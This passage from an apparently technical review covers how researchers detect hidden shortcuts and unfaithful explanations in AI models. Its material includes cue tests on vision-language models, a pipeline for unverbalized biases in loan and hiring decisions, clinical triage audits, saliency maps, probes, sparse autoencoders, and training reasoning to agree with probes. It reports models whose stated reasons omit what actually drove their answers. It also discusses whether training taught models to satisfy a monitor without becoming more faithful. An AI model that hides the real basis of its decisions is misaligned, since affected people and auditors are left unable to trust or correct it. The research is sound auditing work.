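The classifiers in these experiments don't write explanations, but Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, ran cue tests on vision-language models that do. They asked about simple scenes, for example what colour an eight-sided polygon was. They then added a written hint, marks on the image suggesting a wrong option, or both, without changing the polygon.

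With the marks alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the endorsed wrong answer on 44 of 50 scenes that it had got right without them, and it didn't mention the marks on 40 of those 44. With the written hint added, it chose the wrong answer on 49 scenes but left both cues unmentioned on only six, so its explanations became more open even though its answers got worse. Silent errors didn't fall in every case. They rose in one of the four models on the polygons, and in all four on a second task based on photographs.

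Most explanations disclosed the written hint. Of the explanations for the 49 wrong answers with both cues present, 35 named only the hint, three named only the marks, five named both and six named neither. An auditor who checked only whether the model had cited "a cue" would count 43 of the 49 as disclosed, although only eight mentioned the marks. Similarly, a radiology report might cite a request form that suggests a pneumothorax, as the explanations cited the hint, but leave out a drain, as most left out the marks. An auditor therefore has to score each cue separately.

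Asking for disclosure didn't solve the problem either. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues told the model to state its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, silent errors on 40 polygon scenes fell from six to none, but total wrong answers stayed at 39.

### Proposing and testing cues automatically

All of these tests began with a cue that somebody already suspected. For text, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the suspicion as well. Their pipeline looks for unstated influences, which they call unverbalized biases. They use "bias" descriptively, so a detected factor may turn out to be a reasonable one. They applied the pipeline to seven models and three tasks: screening job applicants, approving loans and admitting students. It has six steps:

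1. Sort the inputs into ten groups by similarity, take three from each, and have a language model propose concepts that might sway a decision. This model sees the inputs but none of the decisions.
2. For each concept, have a language model write two versions of an input, one with more of the concept and one with less. Another model rejects concepts whose edits change something else as well.
3. Drop any concept that the tested model already cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary answers.
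4. Run the tested model on both versions of many inputs and collect the *flips*, the pairs in which its decision differs.
5. Drop any concept that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the flips.
6. Test whether the remaining flips favour one version more than chance would explain, with a stricter threshold because there are many concepts.

The fourth to sixth steps run in stages, each with more inputs than the last. The pipeline drops a concept early if it has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance, and accepts one early only if the evidence is very strong. This saves about a third of the computation.

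For Claude Sonnet 4 on the loan task, few of the proposed concepts survived:

| After this step | Concepts left |
|---|---|
| A language model proposes concepts | 256 |
| Removing duplicates | 191 |
| Removing concepts with faulty edits | 152 |
| Removing concepts cited in ordinary answers | 84 |
| Removing concepts cited in flips | 25 |
| Testing for significance | 3 |

One of the three was religion. The two versions of each application had the same financial details and differed in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Over 2,500 inputs, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one version, but in the other it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the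 same ratio.

Ethnicity, another of the three, had an effect of 6.0 points and a citation rate of 1.7%. In the published example, a janitor reported an annual income of $156,564. When the application listed him as Caucasian, Claude wrote that the figure was implausibly high for a janitor and might indicate fraud, and rejected him. When it listed him as African American, Claude described "a strong income level" and approved the loan. Each explanation is plausible on its own, so a reader would need to see both to suspect that something other than the income had determined the decision.

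All the gender effects the pipeline detected favoured women, and all the race effects favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. They also compared two models built on the same base, one trained to reason at length and one trained conventionally. The pipeline found three unstated influences in each model, but not the same three. In each case it had discarded about 97% of the significant concepts because the model cited them.

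### McNemar's test on the flips

Flips also happen by chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. McNemar's test asks whether they lean in one direction. The following counts are invented, but they reproduce the size of the religion effect:

| | Approved with the majority religion | Rejected with the majority religion |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved with the minority religion** | 1,300 | 224 |
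| **Rejected with the minority religion** | 132 | 844 |

In 2,144 of the 2,500 pairs the decision is the same both times. These pairs contain no information about direction, so the test ignores them. Of the 356 flips, 224 favour the minority religion and 132 the majority one. The effect is the difference divided by the number of pairs:

(224 − 132) / 2,500 = 0.037

If religion made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 178 would go each way. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the test statistic is

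(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 92² / 356 = 23.8

A value this large would occur by chance about one time in a million. Arcuschin and colleagues report a similar *p*-value for the real data, 9 × 10⁻⁷.

The threshold has to be strict because the pipeline tests so many concepts. At the usual level of 0.05, testing 84 concepts with no effect would produce about four false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of concepts tested, which here gives 0.0006. Meeting that threshold requires a statistic of about 11.8, and the invented counts give one well above it.

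Arcuschin and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 7.0 percentage points for the religion effect, which looks weak next to such a small *p*-value. They calculated it with a method for two separate groups of applicants, which ignores the pairing. For the invented counts, an interval that uses the pairing would run from about 2.2 to 5.2 points. The same method probably explains why a third of the 52 influences they report have intervals that include zero, even though all 52 passed the corrected test.

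### What the pipeline can get wrong

On its own, the pipeline tests only the concepts that the language model proposes after processing 30 inputs. Arcuschin and colleagues ran the loan task five times on one model and found a gender effect every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. The pipeline would probably miss more in medical data. A language model given radiology requests might propose age or insurance, but is unlikely to propose image compression or the metal token in the corner of the image. An auditor can also supply concepts, such as attributes found in a data audit.

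Edits to text have side effects too. In one example, Gemma 3 27B rejected a loan application written in casual language and approved a version edited to sound formal. The casual applicant wanted a holiday to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal one wanted time for "my family and me to recharge". The edit had added a family as well as a formal tone, and either could have changed the decision. This pair passed the quality check, which removed 42% of the candidate concepts overall.

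A control edit can help narrow down which aspect of a cue affects a model's answer. QwQ-32B, one of the seven models, was more likely to accept job applicants who spoke Spanish, even though the job description listed no language requirement. Arcuschin and colleagues ran the test on four other models with Spanish, French, German and Mandarin. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 percentage points, while the effects of French and German were between −2.5 and 2.0 points. Mandarin had a large effect on only one model. The preference for Spanish speakers may therefore reflect ethnic association more than language skills, but each comparison had only 200 pairs and none of the effects was statistically significant after correction.

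The judge that decides whether a concept is "cited" also makes mistakes. It has to distinguish repeating a fact from using it as a reason, and it agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 responses. When it was wrong, it tended to find citations that the annotators did not, so the pipeline is more likely to miss an unstated influence than to report a false one. In a check with planted biases, the pipeline detected 34 of the 40 that a model was instructed to conceal and correctly excluded all 40 that it was instructed to state. In all six misses, the judge had mistaken ordinary financial language for a citation.

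The 30% cut-off matters more for how an auditor reads the results. In one model, fluent English raised acceptance of job applicants by 21.5 percentage points, far more than religion changed loan decisions. The pipeline set that effect aside because the model cited English fluency in 79% of its responses. The pipeline also drops a concept cited in 35% of flips, even though nearly two-thirds of the flips never mention it. Filtering this way is sensible in a search for hidden influences, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a shortcut should report both the effect and the citation rate, without filtering on either.

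### Clinical vignettes

Medical researchers have long used *vignettes*, short descriptions of invented or anonymised patients, to test whether a doctor's decision depends on who the patient is. The same design works as a cue test for language models. An early example, *A vignette-based evaluation of ChatGPT's ability*, varied race, gender and insurance across 96 vignettes and asked ChatGPT to explain each answer.

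In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same patient, who had had two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. These symptoms may mean raised pressure in the skull and need urgent attention whoever has them. One part of the experiment added only a sentence giving the patient's ZIP code, from either a rich or a poor area of the same city or region. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent patients from the poor areas to the emergency room 75.1% of the time and those from the rich areas 63.7% of the time, a difference of 11.4 percentage points. The poor area had the higher rate in all six pairs.

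None of 2,100 Gemini responses to prompts with a ZIP code mentioned income, cost, access to care, location or the ZIP code itself. The responses listed the same clinical warning signs regardless of the decision.

Of the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no gap and GPT-5.4-mini had a gap of 2.0 points that just reached statistical significance. Wong does not count that gap as an effect because the poorer area had the higher rate in only two of the six pairs. Both models did respond when patients stated their circumstances outright. Claude, for example, sent every uninsured patient to the emergency room but only 63% of those with private insurance. A test that used explicit statements alone would not have shown that only Gemini acts on the ZIP code.

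The ZIP code is a shortcut if the question is how dangerous the symptoms are, but it could be relevant to where the patient should go. An uninsured patient may be unable to see a specialist next week, and an emergency room has to treat everyone, so a doctor might reasonably send that patient there. Wong replies that a ZIP code describes an area, not a person, that the patient can't challenge an assumption the model never states, and that all of these patients needed urgent care. The last point is the strongest, since it means Gemini was sending too few of the richer patients to the emergency room. The experiment covers only one set of symptoms, though, and ZIP codes also correlate with race, so the model may not have been responding to income.

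Cues can affect a diagnosis more when the evidence is ambiguous. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 vignettes in which the clinical text stayed identical while a header changed the patient's gender, race, age, income, English proficiency or place of residence. When the case was clear, ten model configurations diagnosed anorexia almost unanimously. When the symptoms could also fit depression, the odds of a depression diagnosis were 6.1 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and 9.6 times as high for Latine patients as for White patients.

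As with planted hints, a shift in the odds hardly changes an answer that is already nearly certain. A cue test on textbook cases can therefore miss a model's heavy dependence on the cue in harder cases. For pneumothorax, the tester should include films with a faint or partly hidden pleural line. McCalla and colleagues also note that their design shows the header caused the change but not why the model responded to it.

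### How often the answer would have changed anyway

To interpret a changed answer after an edit, the tester needs to know how often the model changes its answer without one. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026) reports that adding demographic details to the prompt changed the diagnosis on dental X-rays in 3.2% of comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7.4% for GPT-5.4 and 14.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These changes could be large effects of the added details or mostly noise. In one study of clinical agents, repeating the same prompt changed the chosen action in 2.5% to 23.7% of cases, depending on the model.

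Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, swapped the patient's gender and first name in 9,346 emergency cases. Five models changed the urgency score in 9.9% to 43.8% of the pairs. For Gemini-3-Flash the rate was 11.7%, compared with 0.4% when they repeated a case unchanged. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the rate in four of the five models.

Nemotron-3-Super had the highest rate, changing 43.8% of its scores, but the changes went almost equally in both directions, with 0.92 women underrated for every man. DeepSeek-V3.1 underrated women the most relative to men, at 2.15 women for every man. McNemar's test measures this imbalance, so it would single out DeepSeek. It can miss a model like Nemotron, which may respond strongly to gender but in different directions for different patients.

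Young and Matthews also changed the gender while keeping the name. In DeepSeek, the imbalance against women remained, at 1.57 to 1. In Gemini, the imbalance disappeared, although it had been 1.34 to 1 when the name changed too. "Gender" was therefore a different cue for the two models, and a test with only one name per group can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the name.

Their later audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), used two names for each group in its first study and compared every patient with a White man with the same case and random seed. Seventeen models in 24 configurations assessed pain and recommended treatment. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger study was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and the differences in pain ratings were all equivalent to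 zero within one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise, and the first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Null results like these are useful because they are reported with the size of the effect the test could have missed.

The comparison case needs the same care. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one phrase to each case, such as a need for an interpreter, and compares the result with the unedited case. A different answer could then be due to what the phrase says or to the presence of any extra phrase. Adding a neutral phrase of similar length to the comparison case would control for this. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on the source hospital could likewise swap one hospital's name for another's, so that every version contains a name.

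Researchers can also compare the explanations directly instead of asking a judge what they cite. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta et al., 2025) changed only the patient's pronouns and measured how similar in meaning GPT-4.1's reasoning was across the versions. This method can find cases where the reasoning shifts, but it would have missed the Gemini ZIP code case, where the decision changed and the reasoning stayed almost the same.

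### From an average to one patient

A rejected applicant cannot tell from an effect of 3.7 points over 2,500 applications whether religion was the reason. In the invented table, 132 decisions flipped against the overall trend and 224 flipped with it. If all 132 were due to chance, and chance produces equally many flips each way, then about 132 of the 224 were also due to chance. Religion would account for the remaining 92, or 41%. Even for an applicant whose decision flipped in the expected direction, chance would be the more likely cause.

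Running the same case many times shows whether changing only the shortcut shifts the model's answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. After they swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

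Matton and colleagues measure the effect of a concept on a single question by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers before and after the edit. With *p* as the share of each answer before the edit and *q* as the share after it, the divergence is

Σ *q* log(*q* / *p*)

which is zero if the edit changes nothing. For the nurses it is 0.70 × log(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30 / 0.74) = 0.42, using natural logarithms. When a concept has several alternative values, they average over them. They then calculate how often the explanations imply that each concept mattered, and correlate the two sets of figures across all the concepts in the question. A high correlation means that the explanations mostly cite what really changes the answer. The nurse question would do badly, because gender has a large effect and a citation rate of zero. On medical exam questions, they also found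 explanations that misrepresented which evidence had influenced the answer.

Running the model many times on each question takes a lot of compute, so Matton and colleagues use fewer runs and base each question's estimate partly on results from questions with similar concepts. This works if a concept affects answers about as strongly across the dataset, even when the direction of its effect varies. It is less suitable for a patient whose film is unlike the others.

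When only one X-ray is in dispute, an auditor can run the model many times on both the original film and a copy edited to remove the chest drain. Suppose a radiologist confirms that nothing else in the copy has changed, and a vision-language model reports a pneumothorax in 45 of 50 runs on the original and 20 of 50 on the copy. The drain then raised the chance of that diagnosis for this patient from 40% to 90%. If only two of the 45 reports on the original cite the drain as a reason, the other 43 omit a feature that more than doubled the chance of their conclusion.

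## Looking inside the model: saliency maps, probes and learned features

Editing an X-ray can show that a cue changes the model's answer, but only if someone suspects the cue and can change it without altering the rest of the image. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also trace which pixels affect its score, find out what information its internal state contains, and change that state directly. Changing the state directly avoids having to remove a chest drain from the image without disturbing the lung behind it.

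### What a saliency map computes

A saliency map colours each pixel by its influence on the model's score. If *s* is the score for pneumothorax and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*, the simplest map shows the gradient

∂*s* / ∂*x*ᵢ

which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Raw gradients are noisy, and several methods try to clean them up. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. Guided backpropagation discards negative contributions while working backwards through the network. Grad-CAM uses the coarse grid of a late layer, so its maps are blurred patches.

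Suppose the map for the opening case highlights the part of the lung where the report describes the pleural line. This would not confirm the report, although a radiologist might read it that way. The drain runs through the same part of the chest, and a blurred patch covers both. Even a sharp map shows only which pixels influenced the output, not what the model detected in them. A model that responded to a scanner's typical contrast could also produce a map that highlights the lungs.

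A gradient can also miss a cue that the model would use on another film. For example, the model that accepts either the line or the drain might score a film by the larger of two internal signals, one for each cue. If the line's signal is 1.0 and the drain's is 0.9, a small change to the drain's pixels doesn't affect the score, so the gradient there is zero and the map shows only the line. The model would still report a pneumothorax on a healthy lung with a drain.

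### Can people find a shortcut from the maps?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in models so that they knew what a correct explanation should show. In one task, models estimated a child's age group from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of the pre-puberty group. They then added the cue to images that a model had placed in other groups, and counted the model as relying on it if the prediction changed to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. For comparison models without a planted shortcut, the rate was below 10%.

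The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the cue. Their similarity measure is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and they treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. These are the results for the hospital tag on the hand X-rays:

| Similarity to a map of the tag alone | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
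| Model that relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model shown the same tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. On another task, dog breed recognition, the sound model's plain gradient map was closer to the ideal than the shortcut model's (0.76 against 0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed when a model relied on the blurred background.

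An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may look only at films without it. On those films, the maps from the shortcut model and the sound model had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation. This is weak on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did differ. But an auditor with only one model has no sound version to compare it with, and its maps would not show that a tag was missing.

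Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or the results of a concept activation method called TCAV. TCAV starts from examples of a concept that the user supplies, such as images with stripes. It finds the direction in the model's internal state that distinguishes these examples from other images, then measures how often moving along that direction raises the score for a given answer. The median ratings were:

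| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told about shortcuts | Sound model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

None of the explanations led participants who hadn't been warned about possible shortcuts to reject the shortcut model, though the explanations lowered their median confidence in it from 4 to 3. Among participants who had been warned, only the group using TCAV rejected the model. TCAV worked only for cues that people could see, and it failed to detect reliance on the blur even when the researchers tested for the blur directly.

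The participants weren't radiologists reading X-rays, so the ratings may not apply in a hospital. Other tests with planted shortcuts, which Adebayo and colleagues summarise, had similar results. Zhou and colleagues found that saliency methods were ineffective for cues that people can't see. Bastings and colleagues found that for text, the best method depended on the task and the shortcut. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some of these explanations may be effective even when nobody knows the shortcut in advance.

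### Comparing maps across models

If one map is hard to interpret, an auditor can compare maps from several models across a whole dataset. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, developed a method called OSCAR for cues whose location is unknown, such as the signs of a patient's sex in a chest X-ray. The auditor has to know each patient's sex but not where it shows in the image. The method works as follows:

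1. Take the model under test, a second model trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and a third trained to predict the patient's sex.
2. Make a saliency map from each model for every test image.
3. Divide the images into regions and rank the regions by their average importance in each map.
4. Take the median rank of each region over all the images, which gives one ranking per model.
5. Measure how far the tested model's ranking agrees with the sex model's, after removing what the balanced model's ranking explains.

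The last step uses a partial correlation. If *r* is the ordinary correlation between two rankings, and *T*, *S* and *B* stand for the tested, sex and balanced models, it is

(*r*ₜₛ − *r*ₜᵦ *r*ₛᵦ) / √[(1 − *r*ₜᵦ²)(1 − *r*ₛᵦ²)]

Suppose the tested model's ranking correlates at 0.80 with the sex model's. If both rankings correlate at 0.50 with the balanced model's, the partial correlation is 0.73. If both correlate at 0.85 with the balanced model's, the partial correlation is only 0.28, because most of the agreement reflects regions that any model would use for this diagnosis.

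In one experiment on diagnosing pleural effusion, 9,950 of the 10,000 training X-rays showed either a woman with an effusion or a man without one. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the method of dividing the image. They fell towards zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced. OSCAR can therefore measure how strongly a model has learned a shortcut, even when no human can point to that shortcut in the image.

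The method was less successful at locating the cue. Achara and colleagues weakened the suspect regions while the model was running and checked whether its worst-group accuracy improved. On face photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8% for one network. On the X-rays, it rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% for the other. They suggest that the signs of sex are spread across the chest, so there may be no small region to suppress. The method also needs images that roughly line up. They treat the balanced model only as an approximate reference, because balancing the training data makes a model less likely to learn the shortcut but doesn't rule it out.

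### Probes and the gap between encoded and used

A *linear probe* tests what information a model's internal state contains. For each film, the model produces a list of numbers, *z*, on its way to an answer. The tester labels some films for drains and fits a weight to each number, leaving the model itself unchanged:

probe score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*

If this score separates new films with drains from those without, the model encodes the drain. The weights define a direction in the space of the model's internal states, and films with drains lie further along it.

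A simplified model with only two internal numbers shows why this doesn't settle whether the model uses the drain. One number is 1 if the lung has collapsed and 0 otherwise, and the other is 1 if there is a drain. Two models share this internal state but calculate their diagnosis differently:

| | Diagnostic score | Collapse and drain | Collapse only | Drain only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the lung | 2 × collapse | 2 | 2 | 0 |
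| Model that uses mainly the drain | collapse + 3 × drain | 4 | 1 | 3 |

If each model reports a pneumothorax when its score exceeds 1.5, one model detects every collapsed lung and the other misses all the untreated cases, even though a probe detects the drain with perfect accuracy in both models.

Achara and colleagues also found, in real networks, that a probe can read a shortcut feature almost as well when the network relies on it less. They trained probes to read the patient's sex from a network that diagnosed pleural effusion. The probes' AUC was 0.924 when the network's training data were heavily biased and 0.909 when they were balanced, although the balanced network did much better in its worst group.

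Pathology models identify the medical centre just as readily. De Jong and colleagues found that the most extreme model did so almost perfectly, and that models better at recognising the centre tended to be better at recognising cancer. They ask whether some of the accuracy on cancer comes from features of the centre, but a detailed representation could also help with both tasks. Probe results alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

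*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the centre a slide comes from affects the diagnosis. The researchers trained slide classifiers on top of six frozen pathology models, varying how strongly the centre predicted the label. They measured this association with Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 to 1. With two centres, 100 cancer slides and 100 benign ones, *V* is 0 if each centre supplies half of each kind. It is 0.5 if one centre supplies 75 of the cancer slides and 25 of the benign ones, and 1 if it supplies all the cancer slides and no benign ones. In the test slides *V* was always 0, so a classifier that had learned to use the centre would do worse. Accuracy fell across the models and datasets as *V* in the training slides rose, and most combinations deteriorated substantially at the highest levels. The classifiers therefore used the centre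 information encoded by the models when it helped predict the label in training.

Removing the encoded information does not reliably fix the problem. Carretero and colleagues applied ComBat, a standard correction that removes each centre's typical shift and scale from the internal numbers. A score combining accuracy and robustness fell in 34 of 48 combinations and rose in 14. Some information about the centre may also be harmless. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) reports that, in stomach slides, subtracting each hospital's average reduced the accuracy of identifying the hospital from 91.0% to 70.9%. Always naming the most common hospital would score 52%. Stronger corrections brought the accuracy of identifying the hospital below 60% but did not improve the diagnosis further.

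Researchers also use probes to follow a prediction through a network. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes to MedCLIP's image network, one after each of its 16 blocks and one at the end. These probes predicted pneumothorax, not the presence of a drain. The researchers measured each probe's confidence as the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5. Confidence stayed low for the first 13 blocks, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for X-rays with a pneumothorax. Among X-rays without one, confidence was higher when there was a drain.

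Boland and colleagues had earlier found that confidence rose in the late layers when the planted shortcut was a small object, and in the early layers when it was noise spread over the whole image. Pedersen and colleagues therefore took the late rise as a sign that MedCLIP uses drains. This is weak evidence, because the model could also recognise a collapsed lung in its late layers. The measure also ignores which diagnosis the confidence favours, so higher confidence on a healthy film with a drain could mean a more confident "no pneumothorax". Pedersen and colleagues' final probe also performed almost equally well with and without drains, and their drain labels contained errors.

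### Removing or adding a direction

To test whether a model uses information that a probe can read, researchers change the internal state along the relevant direction and let the model finish its calculation. If **v** is a direction of length 1 that represents the drain, *ablation* removes it:

**z**′ = **z** − (**z** · **v**) **v**

*Steering* adds a chosen amount of it:

**z**′ = **z** + α**v**

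In the simplified models, ablation sets the drain's number to 0. On a film with both a collapse and a drain, the score of the model that uses the lung stays at 2. The other model's score falls from 4 to 1, and it stops reporting a pneumothorax. Steering adds 1 to the drain's number. On a healthy film, this raises the other model's score from 0 to 3, so it reports a pneumothorax that isn't there. Ablation and steering are both cue tests carried out inside the model instead of on the film.

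In real data, most chest X-rays with drains show collapsed lungs, so the direction in the model that separates X-rays with and without drains partly represents the collapse. Removing that direction would also remove legitimate evidence. A tester can reduce this problem by comparing X-rays with and without drains among patients who have the same diagnosis. As a control, the tester can remove a random direction of similar size.

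Ablation can also remove too little. When Achara and colleagues removed the direction for the patient's sex from their biased classifiers, classification performance did not change. Yet sex appeared to play a part, since balancing the training data by sex had considerably improved performance on the worst group. The classifiers may have represented sex in more than one direction, so they could still use it after the edit. A changed answer is therefore stronger evidence that a model uses a feature than an unchanged answer is that it doesn't, provided that the control edit does not change the answer.

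### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and ablation need someone to name the concept first. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead learns a large set of directions from the internal states themselves, without labels. It describes each state as a sum of a few of them:

**z** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Each **d** is the direction of one learned *feature*, and *f* is how active the feature is on a particular input. Training minimises the error of this reconstruction, usually with a penalty on the total activity:

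‖**z** − Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ‖² + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ|

Some versions keep the *k* most active features and set the rest to zero. Either way, only a few features are active at once, and researchers hope that each will stand for something a person can recognise. A researcher then names a feature after looking at the inputs that activate it most.

Learned features also allow a finer test of what a probe has found. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's weights, and again by how strongly a small change in each feature affected the model's "true" or "false" answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. That is more than the one or fewer expected by chance, but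 the small overlap means that the probe and the answer depended largely on different features.

Removing 16 features that were high on both lists changed 13.0% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 26.9%. Removing equal numbers of features from the probe's list alone changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model still answered "true" or "false" every time, so the edits hadn't simply broken it. In a test of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from true to false and four changed from false to true, which also suggests a specific effect.

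The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. In that test, 12.2% of answers changed for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe's own. The study covers one probe and one text model, but it gives a reason not to assume that the parts of the internal state a drain probe reads most strongly are the parts that produce the diagnosis.

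### Finding a shortcut that nobody labelled

In an experiment on the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used learned features to search for shortcuts in a pneumothorax classifier. They chose 1,152 training X-rays so that all 576 patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and none of the 576 others did. The classifier could therefore fit the labels by detecting either the pneumothorax or the drain. The classifier consisted of a frozen image network, RAD-DINO, and a trainable final step that computed a weighted sum of the network's 768 outputs.

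The search had five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the network's internal states, allowing 64 to be active at a time.
2. Keep the 120 features that best distinguish the training films with a pneumothorax from those without.
3. Have a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, describe each feature and score from 0 to 10 how likely it is to be a spurious cue, without seeing any drain labels.
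4. Use the features that score 8 or more to sort a further set of films by how strongly they show the suspected cues.
5. Compare films at the two ends of this ordering, separately for patients with and without the disease, to find the directions that represent the cues.

Of the 120 features, Claude gave 38 a score of 8 or more, including chest drains, heart monitor leads, text burned into the image, and the image's borders. This first search found the drains without anyone having to suspect them beforehand. When the researchers asked specifically about tubes and lines, Claude flagged 24.

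A flagged feature could still be one that the classifier encodes but doesn't use, so Fel and colleagues trained classifiers with a penalty on using the flagged directions. For a final step with weights **w** and a flagged direction **v**, moving along **v** changes the score in proportion to **w** · **v**. The simplest penalty is therefore a multiple of

(**w** · **v**)²

which discourages the classifier from responding to the cue but leaves the cue in the network's internal state. The ordinary classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%. A classifier trained on data in which drains didn't predict the disease reached 56.0%. Several penalties on the flagged directions matched or exceeded that figure while using the original, completely confounded films. This is good evidence that the ordinary classifier had been using what Claude flagged, though it doesn't separate the drains from the other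 flagged cues.

The accuracy figures are uncertain because each of the four test groups contained only 25 patients. One patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, and for a group with 14 of 25 correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 73%. Guessing would get about half of each group right, so even the balanced classifier was barely useful for its worst group.

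The search also relied partly on drain labels. The researchers calculated the directions from 600 films balanced by drain status, and they chose the method's settings on a validation set with drain labels. A hospital looking for an unknown shortcut could do neither. The experiment shows that a language model can recognise likely shortcuts among learned features, but a search without any drain labels might correct the classifier less well.

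### Training the explanation to match the inside

None of this shows a doctor reading a report whether its stated reasons are the real ones. In text models, researchers have begun to check the stated reasoning against a probe and train models until the two agree. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, tested this on three open models, partly with multiple-choice questions that contained misleading hints. They labelled a hint as influential if it raised the probability of the hinted answer by more than a set amount. They then trained a linear probe to predict this influence from the model's internal state at the end of the hint. A separate language model judged whether the chain of thought stated that the model had relied on the hint.

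For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| | Reasoning admits the hint | Reasoning doesn't admit it |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe detects influence** | 10.8% | 27.0% |
| **Probe detects no influence** | 4.6% | 57.6% |

The probe detected the hint's influence in 37.8% of Llama's cases, and Llama admitted the hint in 28.6% of those, or 10.8% of all cases. Gemma 2 9B's admission rate was 23.1%. The researchers summarise such a table by averaging two F1 scores, one for cases with influence and one for cases without. Each score is twice the number of cases of that kind where the probe and the model's stated reasoning agree, divided by that doubled number plus the number of cases where they disagree. Llama's scores are 0.41 and 0.78, which average 0.595.

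Hong and colleagues then rewarded the models both for correct answers and for reasoning that agreed with the probe. With the most effective training method on this task, the average rose to 0.689 for Llama, 0.729 for Gemma and 0.707 for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on questions without hints fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. Agreement also improved on a measure based on whether the hint had changed the answer, rather than on the probe, rising from 0.581 to 0.694 for Gemma.

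Higher agreement doesn't always mean that a model discloses more. In Qwen, the largest change (8.2% of cases) was that the reasoning no longer presented hints as influential when the probe detected no influence. This makes the reasoning more accurate, but it wouldn't help an auditor who is looking for reliance on a drain that the report leaves out.

Hong and colleagues also considered whether the models had learned to satisfy the probe without becoming more faithful. For cases where training had brought the reasoning into agreement with the probe, they removed the hint from the question. This changed the answer in 59.5% of cases before training and 62.7% after, so the hint's influence had stayed about the same and training had mainly changed the reporting. On a multiplication task, training changed the calculation itself. Altering the intermediate results in the text changed the output in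 29.0% of such cases before training and 72.0% after.

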